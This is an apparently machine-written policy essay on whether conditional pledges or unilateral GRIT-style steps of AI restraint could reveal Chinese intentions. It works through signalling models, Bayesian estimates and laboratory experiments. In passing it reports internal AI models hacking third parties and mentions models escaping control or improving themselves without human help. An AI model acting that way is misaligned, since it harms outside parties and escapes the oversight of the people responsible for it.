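# Conditional and Reciprocal AI Restraint as a Test of Chinese Intentions

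## Conditional pledges, unilateral steps and the question they are meant to answer

Proposals for conditional and reciprocal AI restraint would slow the development of the most advanced AI in step with China. In some, the United States, or the American companies that build the leading systems, would slow down only if China did the same. In others, the American side would take a small step first and wait for China to respond. Supporters mainly want to give safety research time to catch up. Some also hope to learn from the offer, because Beijing's response might show whether it wants restraint.

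The case against trying rests on a prediction that China would refuse. On September 8, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was to lead the American delegation at AI talks with China later that month, said at a public event, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quoted the remark in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) and disagreed. It wrote that nobody knew how either government would respond to a call for slower development, and that with a technology this dangerous, it would be far more foolish not to find out than to try.

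Bessent's view of the stakes helps explain why an untested belief was enough for him. He told an event hosted by the news site Breitbart that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter", according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). A week later, House Speaker Mike Johnson likewise said that a moratorium would cost America its competitive edge, according to Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

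"The Chinese won't pause" can mean that China would carry on if America stopped alone, or that China would refuse even a mutual slowdown with inspections. People often confuse the two. The blogger Scott Alexander satirized this confusion in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an invented dialogue in which a supporter keeps proposing that both countries slow down and an opponent keeps taking this to mean that America would stop while China races ahead. The supporter would rather discuss the real worries, such as China declining to agree, or agreeing and then cheating in secret. The Center for American Progress noticed a similar ambiguity in Bessent's remark, which could mean either that Chinese cooperation would change his mind or that it would make no difference.

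By November the American government had softened its tone more than its position. Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he wanted a relationship built on "balance and reciprocity", and that the two governments had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the new dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development. It remained a matter of opinion whether Beijing would match an American slowdown.

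### Why slowing down could cost a lead

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies train these models by running a long computation on many thousands of specialised chips. Compute is the computing power used to train and run models. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without necessarily stopping that growth. A limit on training need not affect existing chatbots, which could keep running in both countries.

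The speed of AI development worries people more now that AI models help to build their own successors. The Center for American Progress reports that a leading lab has said this is already under way. It could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which a model improves itself without human help. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked third parties. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked Washington in an open letter to support work with other countries to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, but they did not specify how.

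If a country with a six-month lead unilaterally halts for six months while its rival works at full speed, it loses the lead. Automated research makes the loss worse, because each new model gives the rival better AI researchers, which speeds up its progress. However, followers also learn by copying the leader. Washington accuses Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and to the extent that the accusation is true, a slower leader leaves them less to copy.

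How much of a lead the United States could lose depends on the measure. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, in which the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from more than 1,300 points in May 2023 to 39 in March 2026. The American position looks stronger in compute, and Bessent has drawn attention to it in a news story carried by ArcaMax.

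Bessent also told CNBC in May that America's lead in AI was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails, and that keeping it was "of utmost importance", as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. If he is right, an American slowdown would weaken China's reason to talk. But the same argument makes China's willingness to talk weak evidence that it is concerned about the risk, since a government that is behind has reason to discuss limits on the country ahead whatever it thinks of the risk.

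### The two instruments

A conditional pledge is a promise of restraint that takes effect only once a named counterpart accepts matching restraint. For example, the US president could announce a six-month ban on American companies starting training runs above a stated amount of compute, to take effect only once China accepts the same limit and lets inspectors into its largest data centres.

A unilateral initiative is a step of restraint that one side takes without an agreement, hoping the other side will reciprocate. For example, the president might instead order American companies to wait thirty days between finishing a frontier model and using it to develop the next one. The order would lapse after three months, and the president would offer to lengthen the wait if China imposed one of its own. The psychologist Charles Osgood drew up rules for a series of such steps in 1962 and called the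 approach graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT.

A conditional pledge is safer than a unilateral step if China refuses, because the American side then gives up nothing. This also makes the pledge a weaker test, since a president who expects a refusal can make the offer for show, and Beijing knows this. If China accepts, the danger is that one side cheats and the other is slow to notice. With a unilateral initiative, the American side gives up its thirty days whether or not China responds, and it can control only the size of the step and the date on which it lapses.

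People who agree that AI development should slow down disagree about what to campaign for. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) attacks Alexander's position, which he summarises as support for a global pause but opposition to campaigning mainly for labs to stop unilaterally. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replied that Alexander had picked a weak version of the unilateral pause. In Irving's version, one frontier lab stops its capability research on terms that suit its own teams, moves people to products and alignment (making models do what their makers intend), and resumes training if others do not pause in response. This is a unilateral initiative because the lab moves first.

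Irving also denies that companies will find a conditional pledge strictly easier to accept than a pause. To honour such a pledge, managers have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether their rivals have met the condition, and companies tend not to act on such evidence. The objection applies less to governments, which have intelligence agencies and arms control inspectors to make these judgments.

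### What "Chinese intentions" may mean

Someone who asks about Chinese intentions may want to know whether the Chinese government takes catastrophic AI risk seriously, whether it would accept limits on its own AI development, or whether it would keep to those limits when it could break them undetected. A risk-concerned counterpart is a government that takes the risk seriously, whether or not it trusts the other side enough to agree to anything. A sincere counterpart would keep its side of mutual restraint even when it could cheat undetected. Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating evidence of concern as evidence of sincerity, or a refusal to agree as evidence of unconcern.

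Concern is the easiest of these to find evidence for. In a July 2026 speech at the launch of a Chinese-led body for AI cooperation, President Xi Jinping called on countries to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, gives stronger evidence. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results resembled his company's. Singer concludes that recognition of extreme risks is no longer one-sided. That seems fair, though a laboratory's tests are better evidence of what its researchers worry about than of what agreements China's leadership would sign.

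Chinese leaders could be very afraid of AI and still reject an offer of mutual restraint. Suppose they privately put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten, and Washington offers to freeze frontier training in both countries. The freeze would keep China in second place while it lasted and bring foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres. The leaders might suspect that a later American president would drop the deal as soon as American companies had something new to build. They might also believe that any catastrophe would come from an American lab in a hurry, which the Center for American Progress thinks is probably the Communist Party's view.

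Several sources suggest that actual Chinese reasoning is close to this. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not agree to a pacing deal that makes its second place permanent. It recommends that Washington use "the threat of throttling" to press for a mutual deal, and give up that threat in return for pacing. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts an exchange in which its writer reminded a counterpart in Beijing how long the United States and the Soviet Union had taken to build toward nuclear coordination, and the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

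In *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下"鸿门宴"* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, Li Yuhua compared American calls in September for an AI slowdown to the Hongmen banquet, a feast at which the hosts plotted to kill their guest. Li argued that if China joined a common slowdown, American testing standards might become the world's rules and slow China's efforts to catch up. If it stayed out, Americans would accuse it of shirking its responsibility for AI safety. Li could make this argument and still believe that the risks of AI are real.

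Acceptance does not show that a government is worried about AI either. It might sign to slow a stronger rival or to get something in exchange. Singer recounts that at the first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted an end to export controls. Singer thinks Washington should still refuse to trade chips for safety promises. If it had made that trade, the promises would have shown mainly that Beijing wanted chips.

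Sincerity is even harder to observe, because by definition it shows only when nobody is looking. An insincere government may comply for years if the inspectors are good, which is why verification, each side's means of checking that the other is keeping to an agreed limit, matters so much to these proposals. The Center for American Progress argues that serious talks about pacing don't require mutual trust, only a shared understanding of how severe the risks are. That is plausible for talks, but actual limits require more, because a government that shares the fear will still hesitate to bind itself unless it trusts the other side or can check on it.

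### Who makes the offer and who answers it

Who makes a pledge of restraint affects what the response to it can show. A US president can restrain American companies, and the Trump administration has already used export controls to take two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, off the market for weeks, as the Center for American Progress recounts. Congress moves more slowly but can pass a law that outlasts a president. A company can bind only itself. If Anthropic slowed down and a Chinese company followed, observers would learn something about that company, perhaps only that it was short of chips, but little about the Chinese leadership. If Beijing ignored Anthropic's pledge, they would learn hardly anything, because Anthropic cannot promise that its American rivals will slow down too. A pledge by the American government would test the Chinese government, which can enforce restraint on its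 own companies because their models must already clear government reviews before release.

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for a slower pace, while Bessent and Johnson insisted on staying ahead. The Chinese experts whom Qi interviewed saw no contradiction and thought both camps were trying to contain China.

### What the evidence has to settle

Game theory, laboratory experiments, the history of arms control and the events of 2026 all provide evidence about whether conditional pledges and unilateral steps work. For each kind of evidence, we can ask whether the other side's response reveals its intentions, and whether the side that moves first limits its loss if the other does not reciprocate.

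Type is the game theorist's word for what a player knows about itself and others do not, in this case whether it is sincere. Signalling models treat the matter in full, but the core of it is Bayes's rule:

odds of sincerity after the response = odds before × (probability that a sincere government responds this way ÷ probability that an insincere one does)

Suppose an observer begins with even odds that a government is sincere, and believes that a sincere government would accept a given offer eight times in ten and an insincere one twice in ten. Acceptance then moves the odds to four to one in favor of sincerity. If an insincere government would also accept eight times in ten, because it gives up nothing by signing, the observer learns nothing from acceptance. Likewise, a refusal is almost no evidence of insincerity when the terms are so poor that a sincere government would turn them down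 almost as often as an insincere one.

The loss is the progress the American side gives up between when China fails to reciprocate and when American companies are back at full speed. For the thirty-day wait, one can calculate the maximum loss in advance. Under the six-month ceiling on training, China could gain the full six months if it cheated from the first day and went undetected.

Steps that risk little tend to be poor tests of intentions. The Center for American Progress recommends that both countries publish their research on alignment and on controlling models. It argues that America might gain from publishing even if China did not, because Chinese models would then be less likely to escape control. America would therefore risk little by publishing. But an insincere government could also publish similar research with little sacrifice, so if China did the same, it would be weak evidence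 of whether Beijing would keep to a limit that harmed its interests.

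## What game theory says a matched pledge can reveal

Game theorists use the term reassurance for the problem of how a state that wants only security can convince a wary rival of this. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) showed that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Kydd developed the idea in a 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*.

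### Kydd's model of reassurance

Two states play two rounds, and in each round both choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Each state knows its own type but not the other's. A trustworthy state likes mutual cooperation best, while an untrustworthy one would rather defect while the other cooperates. These types correspond closely to sincere and insincere counterparts. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrate the model with these payoffs:

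| What happens | Payoff to a sincere state | Payoff to an insincere state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects, the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates, the other defects | −1 | −1 |

Both types lose the same amount when a rival exploits them, but only the insincere type gains by exploiting a rival. Trust, in Kydd's sense, is the probability a state assigns to the other being sincere. In a single round with these payoffs, a sincere state would cooperate if its trust was at least one half, and an insincere state would never cooperate.

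With two rounds, a state can use the first to learn about its rival. If the first round's stakes are small relative to the second's, an insincere state may cooperate at first, because it gives up little and might trick its rival into cooperating when more is at stake. If they are too large, even a sincere state may not dare to cooperate. Kydd's result concerns the range in between, where sincere states cooperate and insincere ones defect, so the first move shows which type a state is.

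We can work out where this range begins. An insincere state that defects immediately gains 2α if its rival is sincere, and nothing after that. If it imitates a sincere state instead, it gets α now and 2 later from a sincere rival, but loses α to an insincere one. Defecting immediately is at least as good when 2αt ≥ t(α + 2) − α(1 − t), which simplifies to α ≥ 2t. The same exercise for a sincere state gives the upper limit. When trust is below one half, the first move separates the types if

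2t ≤ α ≤ 2t ÷ (1 − 2t)

At 30% trust, the stakes of the first round must be between 0.6 and 1.5 times those of the second. At 10% trust, the range shrinks to between 0.2 and 0.25. It never disappears, which is why Kydd could write that security-seeking states can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". But a government that slightly misjudges its rival's payoffs could easily set stakes outside such a narrow range.

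Suppose the first step is the thirty-day wait described earlier and the second is the six-month ceiling on training. If we measure stakes by duration, α is about one sixth. At 30% trust, that is far too small to deter an insincere Beijing, which might match the wait just to obtain the ceiling and then cheat. The first step would have to last more than three and a half months to prevent this. Duration is a crude measure of stakes, and nobody knows the real payoffs, but any strategy that starts with a small step, including GRIT, has the same problem.

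Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on 321 people, almost all undergraduates, who played for money. The experimenters assigned each player a type, told both players how likely the other was to be the cooperative type, and set the first-round stakes at 0.2 to 2 times the second-round stakes. Players of the cooperative type made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest, so cooperating at higher stakes revealed more about a player's type, as Kydd would expect.

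But cooperation was much rarer than in the model. Pairs of two cooperative types did best at intermediate stakes, yet only slightly more than 40% of them cooperated in the second round. When initial trust was low, such pairs failed 60 to 80% of the time at intermediate stakes. Many players defected when cooperating would have earned them more on average, and these players were worse at guessing their partner's type. Yoder and Haynes allow that policymakers may be more rational than students. If they aren't, sincere governments will turn down many offers that Kydd's model predicts they would accept, and a refusal is weaker evidence of insincerity than the model implies.

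### Ways of paying for a signal

In Kydd's model, a state makes its signal credible by exposing itself to exploitation. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two other ways, tying hands and sinking costs. A leader ties his hands by putting himself in a position where breaking his word would bring a later penalty, such as the anger of voters. Sinking costs means taking a loss immediately, whatever happens next. A president who publicly promises to accept a specific limit on training if China does the same is trying to tie his hands. If he orders a thirty-day wait, he sinks a cost, because American companies can't recover the lost time.

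In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, whether they signal by sinking costs or by tying their hands, and on average they do better by tying their hands. But one act can do both. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilising troops costs money whatever happens and also raises the chance of winning a war, and he showed that leaders may then bluff.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Quek noticed that Fearon's categories differ in two respects: when the signaller incurs the cost, and whether that cost depends on what it does later. Combining the two gives four kinds of signal. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

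| Kind of signal | When the signaller pays | Examples from the CSET brief |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | Immediately, whatever it does later | Licensing rules for algorithms; large testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Continuing verification; accounting for the use of chips in data centres |
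| Reducible costs | Immediately, but good conduct can win some of it back | Investment in AI models that people can interpret more easily |

A Chinese match could combine several of these costs. Beijing might lose a month of research, pay for inspections every year and risk its reputation on a public promise. In Quek's experiments, sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands made a signal more credible only when the costs were high, while reducible costs helped even when low. This suggests that a short wait would do little for credibility, because its cost is small and mostly sunk.

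Patell and Guest (*Demonstrating Restraint*, 2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They conclude that sunk costs would do little to convince them, because an aggressive state on its way to overwhelming power has even more reason than a restrained one to accept such costs to look harmless. Tying hands works in their basic model only if the penalty for breaking the commitment is at least as large as the aggressive state's gain from breaking it. Even then, aggressive and restrained states would both keep the commitment, so keeping it would not reveal which type a state is.

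By the same reasoning, an insincere Chinese government would make very large sacrifices to enter an AI agreement if cheating on it could bring military dominance. Patell and Guest add that a country's type can change, since new leaders arrive and existing ones may want different things once they have more power. A matched pledge in 2027 would therefore be weaker evidence of China's intentions in 2032 than of its intentions at the time.

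### How far a match should move an estimate

Suppose, for illustration, that Washington thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing is sincere. It believes a sincere government would match a particular offer 60% of the time and an insincere one 20% of the time. In 100 hypothetical cases that fit these beliefs, Beijing is sincere in 30, matching the offer in 18 and refusing in 12. It is insincere in the other 70, matching in 14 and refusing in 56.

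If China matches, it is one of the 32 that match. Of these, 18 are sincere, so Washington's estimate of sincerity rises to about 56%. If China refuses, it is one of the 68 that refuse, of which 12 are sincere, and the estimate falls to about 18%. Even after a match, the odds that China will keep the deal are only slightly better than even.

If the offer came with checks so good that only 2% of insincere governments would match it, the expected number of insincere matches would fall from 14 to 1.4, and a match would raise the estimate to about 93%. A refusal would lower it to about 15%, not much further than before. Better checks therefore make a match much more informative, but a refusal only slightly more so.

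This assumes that the checks don't make sincere governments less willing to match the offer. Some would be less willing, because inspectors can also be spies. If the checks also cut the sincere matching rate from 60% to 20%, a match would still raise the estimate to about 81%, but Washington would see one only about 7% of the time. A refusal would leave the estimate at 26%, close to where it began. If Beijing said nothing, Washington would have to guess how often sincere and insincere governments stay silent, and the two rates might be almost the same.

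### When an insincere government will match

Those matching rates depend on incentives. Let *G* be the ground that an insincere government would gain on the United States by cheating undetected during an American slowdown. Let *q* be the chance that the Americans catch it before it benefits, and *C* what it pays to match, including the progress it really gives up, the expense of hiding the rest and any penalty it expects. If we measure all the gains and costs in months of progress, it will match when

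(1 − q) × G > C

Suppose Beijing could honestly match a thirty-day wait to win American agreement to a six-month ceiling that it intends to break. It would lose one month by waiting and gain six by breaking the ceiling undetected, so it will match unless the chance of detection is at least five in six. If the first step lasts three months instead, a one-in-two chance of detection is enough to deter it.

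The smallest first step that an insincere government will refuse therefore sets it back by (1 − q) × G. If America takes a step of the same size first and China does not respond, America loses roughly the same amount. A one-month step is safer for America than a three-month step, but an insincere government is more willing to copy it. Better detection eases this trade-off. A step of about eighteen days would be enough with a 90% chance of catching cheats, but without inspectors the step would have to be at least the full six months.

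A matched pledge can distinguish a sincere government from an insincere one only if the sincere one accepts and the insincere one refuses. The sincere government will accept only if it expects to gain more from mutual restraint than it fears losing if the United States cheats. A large step may deter both, and then Washington learns nothing from a refusal.

The two instruments also reward an insincere government differently. If Beijing accepts a conditional pledge, it gets the whole American slowdown. Under a unilateral initiative, it gets the first thirty days whatever it does, and matching earns it only the extension and perhaps some goodwill. An insincere government therefore has less reason to match a unilateral step, so a match is better evidence of sincerity. However, Washington slows down for those thirty days even if Beijing never matches.

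China's position as the follower makes a matched pledge harder to interpret. In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) argues that a rising state with hostile aims has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, since cooperation keeps stronger states from trying to stop its rise. In the formula, such a state counts future power as part of *G*. This incentive is why American observers found China hard to read in the early 2000s, when it had shown little sign of wanting to overturn the existing order. Yoder suggests that the stronger side could maintain limited containment whatever the weaker side does, so that a hostile state gains less from insincere cooperation. But a sincere China would also gain less by cooperating.

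Good inspections may also lead an insincere government to comply instead of refusing. Suppose it would like to cheat but sees that it cannot, and it benefits from a slower race because it is short of chips. It would then accept the agreement and keep it for as long as the inspectors stayed. In the example above, the insincere matching rate would not fall to 2%, and a match might leave Washington's estimate close to 30%. Supporters of pacing could be happy with this outcome because both countries would have slowed down, but it would be a poor test of whether Beijing was sincere.

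### Losing to refusal and losing to cheating

America loses almost nothing by making a conditional pledge if China openly refuses, but once China accepts, the condition gives no further protection. If a Chinese laboratory then trains in secret, American companies fall behind until someone discovers the cheating and the companies return to full speed. Suppose cheating begins on the first day of a six-month ceiling, American intelligence discovers it after three months, and the companies need another month to restart their training runs. America would lose four months, or more if the secret models had sped up Chinese research.

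Cheating could take a long time to detect. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses overlap so much that monitoring would require intrusive access to each country's military and economic secrets. Technical verification methods might change this, but an offer that ignores the problem does almost nothing to limit the loss from cheating.

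The fixed end date of a unilateral step limits both losses, but only until America extends the wait in return for China matching it. Renewing the limit one month at a time helps only if inspectors learn something useful before each renewal. Otherwise America may lose six months by renewing a broken agreement six times.

### When a first step is worth taking

A unilateral step breaks even when its expected benefits equal its expected losses. It is worth taking when

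pB + V > rR + sH

- *p* is the probability that China matches the step and keeps its word.
- *B* is what genuine mutual restraint is worth to the United States.
- *V* is the value of what Washington learns from the response.
- *r* is the probability that China does not match.
- *R* is the refusal loss, the progress America gives up before the step ends.
- *s* is the probability that China pretends to match and cheats.
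- *H* is the cheating loss, the progress America gives up before it detects the cheating and recovers.

If we assume that sincere governments keep their word and insincere ones that match will cheat, the first Bayesian example gives a *p* of 0.18, an *s* of 0.14 and an *r* of 0.68. With a refusal loss of one month, a cheating loss of four months and *V* set to zero for now, the step is worth taking only if mutual restraint is worth more to the United States than about 6.9 months of its lead. For a conditional pledge with the same response rates, *R* is zero and the threshold falls to 3.1 months.

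The better checks, which cut the insincere matching rate to 2%, help a conditional pledge much more than a unilateral step. They lower the threshold for the pledge to about 0.3 months, but for the unilateral step only to 4.8 months, because most of the expected loss there comes from open refusal, which inspections do not prevent. The comparison makes the pledge look somewhat better than it is, since a pledge probably attracts more insincere acceptances.

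The value of information depends on whether it would change a decision. If Washington would negotiate a longer agreement only when it thought China was at least 50% likely to be sincere, a match that raised its estimate from 30% to 56% would change its policy. If it required 70%, neither a match nor a refusal would change its policy, and *V* would be zero. Officials who want to test Chinese intentions should be able to say in advance what they would do differently after each response.

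### Is a conditional offer just cheap talk?

A president gives up nothing by making a conditional offer for show, and such an offer looks just like a sincere one, so to this extent it is cheap talk. Even a sincere Beijing has little reason to accept an offer it doubts. Suppose those doubts cut the chance that a sincere Beijing matches from 60% to 25%, while the chance that an insincere Beijing matches stays at 20%. A match then raises Washington's estimate of the probability that Beijing is sincere only from 30% to 35%, and a refusal lowers it to 29%.

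Defenders of conditional pledges can reply that a good offer makes it hard for the proposer to back out. The offer would be specific enough for everyone to know what counts as acceptance, and it would stay open, so the president could not withdraw it when China showed interest. Outsiders could also check whether American companies had stopped. If China accepted and the president then backed out, everyone could see who had broken the promise. A sincere Beijing would therefore have more reason to believe the offer, and a refusal would be stronger evidence that Beijing was not sincere.

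How much this helps depends on who would punish the president for backing out. Yoder thinks audiences punish broken promises of cooperation less than broken threats, and he cites experiments in which the penalty was weaker or absent. American voters may not mind a president who breaks a promise to Beijing, particularly if he says doing so keeps America ahead. Patell and Guest share this doubt, although they also cite evidence from a survey experiment that audience costs could make assurances credible. Allies might object, but only some matter enough to hurt a president, and some would be glad to see the deal fail. Leaders may not want to tie their own hands anyway. In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) says the economist Thomas Schelling recommended this in the 1950s to make commitments credible, but argues that leaders tend to avoid it.

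A law would bind a president more tightly than a speech would. Congress could require the training ceiling to take effect automatically once China had accepted it and admitted inspectors. Patell and Guest discuss a stronger device, in which the United States would place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its commitment, though they admit that this is well outside normal policy. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a partial precedent. Under that deal, after a complaint of serious non-performance, United Nations sanctions returned automatically unless the Security Council voted within a set period to keep them lifted.

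A standing offer also has a drawback that a bluff does not, because it lets Beijing choose when to accept. A sincere government might accept once it feared AI enough, but an insincere one would wait until an American slowdown would help it most, perhaps just after its own laboratories had finished a large training run and just before American companies began theirs. Washington could guard against this with a review date or a right to revise the terms, but either would make the offer easier to abandon and so less credible.

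## Osgood's graduated steps and the laboratory tests of them

Charles Osgood, who devised GRIT, thought the Cold War arms race continued partly because each superpower waited for the other to concede first and met each new threat with an equal one. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he proposed "an arms race in reverse", in which one government would begin a series of small conciliatory steps on its own to put pressure on the other to respond.

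### Osgood's rules

An essay in the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an American magazine, quotes Osgood's ground rules from the book. The initiator must tell the world that it is following a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and must announce each step before carrying it out. The announcements influence how the other side interprets the steps. If American AI companies stopped work for a month without explanation, Beijing might suspect that they had run short of chips or were hiding a breakthrough. It would have less reason to suspect this if the president had announced the pause as the first of a series. Osgood also wanted the opponent to be unable to predict the subject, place or timing of each step before it was announced, presumably so that the opponent could not plan around it.

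Each announcement should include an explicit invitation to reciprocate "in some form". Horowitz (1965) stresses in *Unilateral Initiatives*, a critique of the idea, that the initiator invites a similar response but does not insist on one. China might therefore respond to a thirty-day wait by opening a data centre to visitors. This freedom makes it easier for a government to respond without seeming to obey, but harder for others to tell whether it has responded.

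The initiator then carries out its steps as announced and continues for a considerable time, even if the other side does nothing or a crisis breaks out elsewhere. This rule burdens the initiator most, but a distrustful government may think the first step is a trick and need to see several before it believes they are sincere.

Steps should be easy for the other side to check, and they should vary. Osgood listed cultural, scientific, economic, political and legal steps alongside disarmament, so that the initiator would not keep weakening itself in the same area. The initiator also keeps the ability to retaliate. If the opponent exploits a step, the initiator hits back just hard enough to restore the earlier balance and then returns to conciliation. Bidgood, a nonproliferation researcher who has proposed GRIT for relations between the United States and Russia, notes that Osgood's 1980 list of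 ten criteria put much more emphasis than his earlier work on protecting the initiator if the other side defects.

Finally, the steps become riskier only as the other side reciprocates. Bidgood cites an objection by the international relations scholar Nicholas Wheeler, that nothing in GRIT ensures that a partner who was trustworthy when little was at stake will remain so when the temptation is greater. Suppose, for example, that the American waits last one, two and then four months, and an insincere Beijing matches the first two but secretly ignores the third. If nobody catches it, Beijing gives up three months of progress and gains four. If the third wait lasted only two months, Beijing would give up three months and gain only two. A series that grows slowly is therefore harder to exploit in this way, though it also takes longer to reach limits that matter for safety.

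Osgood's rules also require the steps to express a sincere intention to reduce tensions, because he expected both allies and enemies to see through a pretence. This complicates using GRIT as a test of China, since a president who took a step mainly to expose Beijing's unwillingness would be breaking the rule.

### How GRIT differs from matching and from waiting

A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Like GRIT, this rewards cooperation and punishes exploitation. But a tit-for-tat player need not explain its moves, stops cooperating as soon as the other player fails to reciprocate, and never offers more than it has just received. If two such players fall into mutual defection, they stay there, because each keeps copying the other.

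A government following GRIT could break that deadlock by continuing to cooperate for several rounds. But if each step lasted thirty days and China always refused, the United States would lose thirty days with tit-for-tat and ninety with a series of three GRIT steps. It would lose no time with a conditional pledge, but if both governments made one and each waited for the other to start, neither would slow down.

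Osgood compared GRIT to courtship and negotiated disarmament to marriage. In a courtship, either party can lead, and neither has to agree on the whole sequence of steps beforehand. He thought unilateral steps could give negotiations the momentum they otherwise lacked, so a government could use GRIT to reach a conditional agreement and would not have to choose between them.

### Experiments with programmed opponents

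Psychologists tested these ideas mostly with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In an early test published in 1968, Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick turned the game into a small arms race in which players could convert missiles into factories. They compared a conciliatory opponent with one that matched the player's moves.

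Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University, reviewed the research in 1978 and judged that it broadly supported Osgood. He also ran experiments that separated some parts of the strategy. In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, Lindskold and Collins (1978) had 32 groups and 32 individuals play thirty rounds against an opponent that followed one of four programmed strategies. The GRIT opponent made a general statement of its intentions, announced its choices truthfully and retaliated to some extent when players exploited it. Another opponent used announcements to deceive. Of the other two, one played tit-for-tat without communicating and one cooperated half the time.

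GRIT drew the most cooperation, from groups as well as individuals. Its advantage over silent tit-for-tat suggests that announcements help, and the result for the deceitful opponent shows that they have to be true. But if the players were divided evenly, each strategy faced only eight groups and eight individuals, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large these effects are.

Lindskold's next experiment comes closer to the position of a government that moves first. In *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (Lindskold, 1979), 96 people, half of them women, played three blocks of ten rounds against a simulated player. The simulated player cooperated half the time in the first block. In the second, it either continued like this or switched to announced conciliation with some retaliation. In the third, it always cooperated in both conditions. Some participants chose before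 the simulated player, some at the same time, and some afterwards, when they could see that it had cooperated and exploit this.

People cooperated more with the GRIT player in all three orders of play, including the one in which they could exploit it most easily. In the third block, both versions of the simulated player behaved identically and neither retaliated, but people who had experienced GRIT still cooperated more. The earlier announcements and conduct had apparently changed how they interpreted the same behaviour, as Osgood hoped would happen between governments.

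Experimenters have also varied how hard an opponent retaliated before it turned conciliatory. In one test, people cooperated more with the opponent's first promises if it had earlier answered their penalties with equal ones than if it had taken five or twenty points in response. The effect soon faded, probably because the opponent no longer punished people who exploited its promises. People did not cooperate significantly less with an opponent that had never retaliated than with one that had retaliated equally. Together with Lindskold's third block, these results suggest that a conciliatory player needs some way to punish exploitation while trust is forming and may need it less once people have begun to cooperate. Easing punishment in this way is risky with rivals who may be waiting for it to stop.

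These experiments measured how much cooperation a strategy produced. They did not test whether a cooperative response reveals what kind of player someone is, and a strategy that produces more cooperation can make that harder to infer. Suppose 30 players in 100 would keep an agreement even if they could cheat unseen. If one approach persuades those 30 and 10 others to cooperate, three quarters of those who cooperate are sincere. If a more persuasive approach wins over those 30 and 40 others, the share falls to about 43%. GRIT could therefore slow the AI race more effectively than a less conciliatory offer while giving Washington less evidence of Beijing's intentions.

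### How people read costly signals

More recent experiments test how observers judge a signal when they know its cost. In December 2017, Quek tested the four kinds of costly signal described earlier on 1,707 American adults. Quek asked them to imagine that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from disputed territory. Each participant read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

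| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For the first three kinds, a low-cost threat scored slightly below a free one, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Fearon had suggested one possible explanation, that a half-hearted signal shows the sender is unwilling to pay for a bigger one. Installment costs did worst. Even when high, they did not make the threat significantly more credible than a free one, perhaps because people discount future costs. This is discouraging for the idea that China could build trust mainly by promising to pay for years of inspections.

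In the version with reducible costs, participants read that X had already paid and would recover the money only by keeping its word. The escrow that Patell and Guest discuss is the most similar of the devices proposed for AI restraint. But Quek tested threats of war, and observers may judge promises of restraint differently.

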